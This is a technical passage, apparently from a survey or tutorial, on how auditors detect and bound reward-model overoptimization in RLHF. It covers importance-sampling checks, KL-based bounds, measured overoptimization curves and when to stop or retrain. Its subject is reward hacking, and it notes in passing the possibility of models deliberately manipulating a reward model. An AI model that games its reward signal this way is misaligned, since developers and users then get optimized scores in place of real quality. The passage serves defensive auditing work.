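The same problem affects anyone who reweights old responses to evaluate a new policy. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a sample much larger than the coverage coefficient is enough. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient if the log-ratio varies little across the new policy's responses. In the yes-or-no example, which is a reworded version of theirs, that would be 3,700 samples instead of 2.8 million. But the log-ratio there has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the requirement could be dozens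 of times higher.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the usual check, a small estimated variance, is unreliable, because a sample that has missed all the large ratios looks stable. They suggest trusting the estimate only if the largest ratio's share of the sum of all ratios is small on average, for example below 0.01.

This check also fails on their counterexample. Suppose the new policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million times. A sample of 10,000 reference responses misses it 99% of the time. Every ratio in the sample is then 0.5, and the largest share is only 0.0001. An auditor can still catch the problem because the ratios average 0.5 instead of 1, and because half of the new policy's own responses are identical. If the new policy gave the response a probability of 1% instead, the shortfall in the average would probably be hidden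 by sampling noise, and finding the response would take a few hundred samples from the new policy. The estimate of response TV from reference data, which averages $\max(0, 1-\rho)$, is correct in both cases.

An auditor cannot establish the maximum token divergence by sampling. If 10,000 rollouts contain no token above a chosen limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that the policy produces such a token in fewer than three of every 10,000 rollouts. But the divergence in those few could be any size, as in the earlier example of an isolated context. The auditor should therefore present any bound that uses $D_{\max}$ or $K_{\max}$ as conditional on an assumed maximum.

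### Labelling the new policy's responses

With labelled responses from both policies, the auditor can measure the change in average reward error directly instead of bounding it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1,000 labelled responses from each policy determine the change to within about 0.026 with 95% confidence. Unlike the chi-squared penalty, this margin does not grow with drift. But the measurement applies only to the policies that wrote the responses, and it can miss rare failures.

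If the labels are comparisons, the auditor can check the reward model's predicted win rate against them. If the reward model predicts that the new policy will beat the reference 80% of the time, but people prefer it only 65% of the time, the reward model overstates the improvement. With 1,000 comparisons, the measured rate is accurate to within about three percentage points.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the same sample adds another error. In Tang and colleagues' bound, picking one of $M$ checkpoints adds $\ln M$ inside the square roots of the sampling part. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts with four responses each, choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the sampling part from 0.044 to 0.060. The auditor can avoid most of this increase by testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts.

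### Two audits compared

The first case is best-of-16 sampling with no ties between scores. The second is a reinforcement-learning run that ended 10 nats from its starting model. Gains are in standard deviations of the proxy reward, and error shifts are in standard deviations of the reward error. Both standard deviations are computed under the starting model.

| Quantity | Best of 16 | Run at 10 nats |
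|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.84 | 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | at least 22,000 |
| Largest probability ratio | 16 | unknown |
| Limit on TV | 0.78 (exact value) | 2.24 from Pinsker (vacuous) |
| Cap on proxy gain, Gaussian-like tails | 1.92 | 4.47 |
| Limit on error shift, Gaussian-like tails | 1.92 | 4.47 |
| Limit on error shift, from chi-squared | 2.69 | at least 148 |
| Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million response | 0.0016% | 76% |

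For best-of-16, most of the bounds are informative. With normally distributed scores, the proxy gain is 1.77. If the error's standard deviation is half the proxy's, the chi-squared limit guarantees a true gain of at least 0.42, whatever the error's distribution. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails, the guarantee rises to 0.81. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal, the true gain is 1.32. The chi-squared limit no longer guarantees a true gain once the error's standard deviation exceeds 66% of the proxy's.

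Because the probability ratio is capped, a rate of one harmful response in 10,000 can rise to at most 16 in 10,000, even if the reward model scores harmful responses higher. The auditor can also estimate the error shift from labels on the starting model's responses, weighting each response of rank $u$ by $16u^{15}$. No weight exceeds 16, and 1,000 of these labels give about as precise an estimate as 121 labels on the selected responses.

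For the run at 10 nats, the TV bound is useless and the conclusion depends on an assumption about the error's tails. Suppose the proxy gain is 3 and the error's standard deviation is again half the proxy's. With Gaussian-like errors, the true gain is at least 0.76, but the chi-squared limit allows a loss of 71 or more. The two figures differ only in their assumptions about responses too rare to appear in a sample from the starting model, so the auditor needs labeled responses from the new policy to tell which one to believe.

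A further check shows whether the KL penalty is limiting the drift. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that, at the optimum of the penalized objective, the proxy gain is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The formula follows from writing the optimal policy's log-ratio as $\hat r/\beta$ minus a constant and averaging it under each policy. If $\beta$ is 0.05, in the same units as the gain, and KL is 10 nats in each direction, the formula gives a gain of 1. A measured gain of 3 would then show that the run has not reached its optimum, which for normally distributed scores is at 200 nats. The penalty is therefore not holding the policy at 10 nats, and further training would probably increase the drift.

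### The first measured curves

A worst-case bound does not show where the true reward starts to fall in an ordinary run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

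With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score's gain over the starting model closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, with a height of $a^2/4b$. The second has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

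Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the runs settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would. They warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. An audit of a trained policy should therefore start with a curve from the same training method.

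*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. The team trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, with seven penalty strengths, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Runs with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data do not favour either of Gao and colleagues' two formulas. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to quality, so an auditor cannot use them in place of fresh evaluations.

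### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show that the KL at which quality collapses varies widely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model against proxy reward models much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round of training, the gold score turned sharply negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. At that distance, the Gaussian-like cap on the gain is 20 standard deviations, which is too loose to be a practical limit.

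The same KL can have different consequences even within one family of models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained this way drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL values. At a learning rate where this method quickly overoptimized, ordinary RLHF with a KL constraint stayed stable, so Gao and colleagues' result does not mean that a KL penalty is useless in every setup.

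The amount of preference data also affects how far training can usefully go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With responses selected by best-of-$n$ up to $n = 8{,}192$, the peak gold gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fit the results equally well. For the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better.

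Their theoretical explanation limits the gain to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the chance that a labelled response is relevant to the current prompt. The KL part is the familiar square-root limit. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second part of the limit from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

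In this model, the labels can support a drift of 10 nats only if they include about 11,000 relevant comparisons. The model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a real reward model also generalizes from labelled responses to similar ones, so the budget is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee. Aouad and colleagues have not tested it with human preferences or trained policies.

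### Fitted curves and worst-case bounds

A fitted curve can show where the gain peaks, which none of the bounds can do. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ formula predicts a maximum gain of 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats. At that KL, the square-root limit allows anything from a loss of 3.5 standard deviations to a gain of 3.5.

The bounds show where a curve must be wrong. If the gold score has Gaussian-like tails and a standard deviation of 1, its average cannot fall by more than $\sqrt2\,d$. The illustrative curve falls below that limit beyond $d = 12.1$, or about 146 nats. A curve also describes only the average score in runs like those used to fit it. A different optimizer, or an exploit that earlier policies never found, can change the curve. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward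 model deliberately. A bound still holds in all these cases if its assumptions do.

The gold scores are also a proxy for human approval. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of the preferences in its validation data, so the policy with the highest gold score may not be the one people prefer most.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) combine policies already trained on other rewards to predict, before training, the result of a run on a new reward. They also compute a score in advance that indicates how well the existing policies cover the new reward. Of 23 high-scoring predictions, 20 either recovered at least half of the reward gain or came closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. They caution that the method may miss the exploitation of rare rewards that do not appear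 in its calibration samples.

### Stopping, relabelling or retraining

The clearest reason to stop is that, since the previous checkpoint, the average reward error has risen by more than the proxy reward, and the difference is larger than the sampling error. This means the true reward is falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that under best-of-$n$ the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so once it has risen and begun to fall, a larger $n$ cannot make it rise again. No such theorem covers reinforcement learning, but the measured curves give little reason to expect a recovery.

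If the labels leave the sign of the true gain uncertain, the auditor should collect more labels from the new policy. If half of all labelled responses come from the starting model and half from the new policy, the new policy's probability ratio to this mixture is at most 2, so its chi-squared divergence from the mixture is at most 1. The average reward error can then differ between the two policies by at most two standard deviations, measured over the mixture. For the run at 10 nats, labels from the starting model alone gave a limit of at least 148 standard deviations.

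A reward model that is clearly wrong on the new policy's responses needs retraining on labels for those responses. Wolf and colleagues compared retraining methods over four rounds of labelling and training. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, and averaging the old reward models did not match it at the smaller proxy size. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Even in the later rounds, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again at high KL, which comparing only their averages can miss.

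In the same experiments, restarting each round from the supervised starting model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimized checkpoint overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, even with newer reward models. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A developer who detects overoptimization will probably have to discard the affected checkpoint, so it is worth keeping earlier ones.
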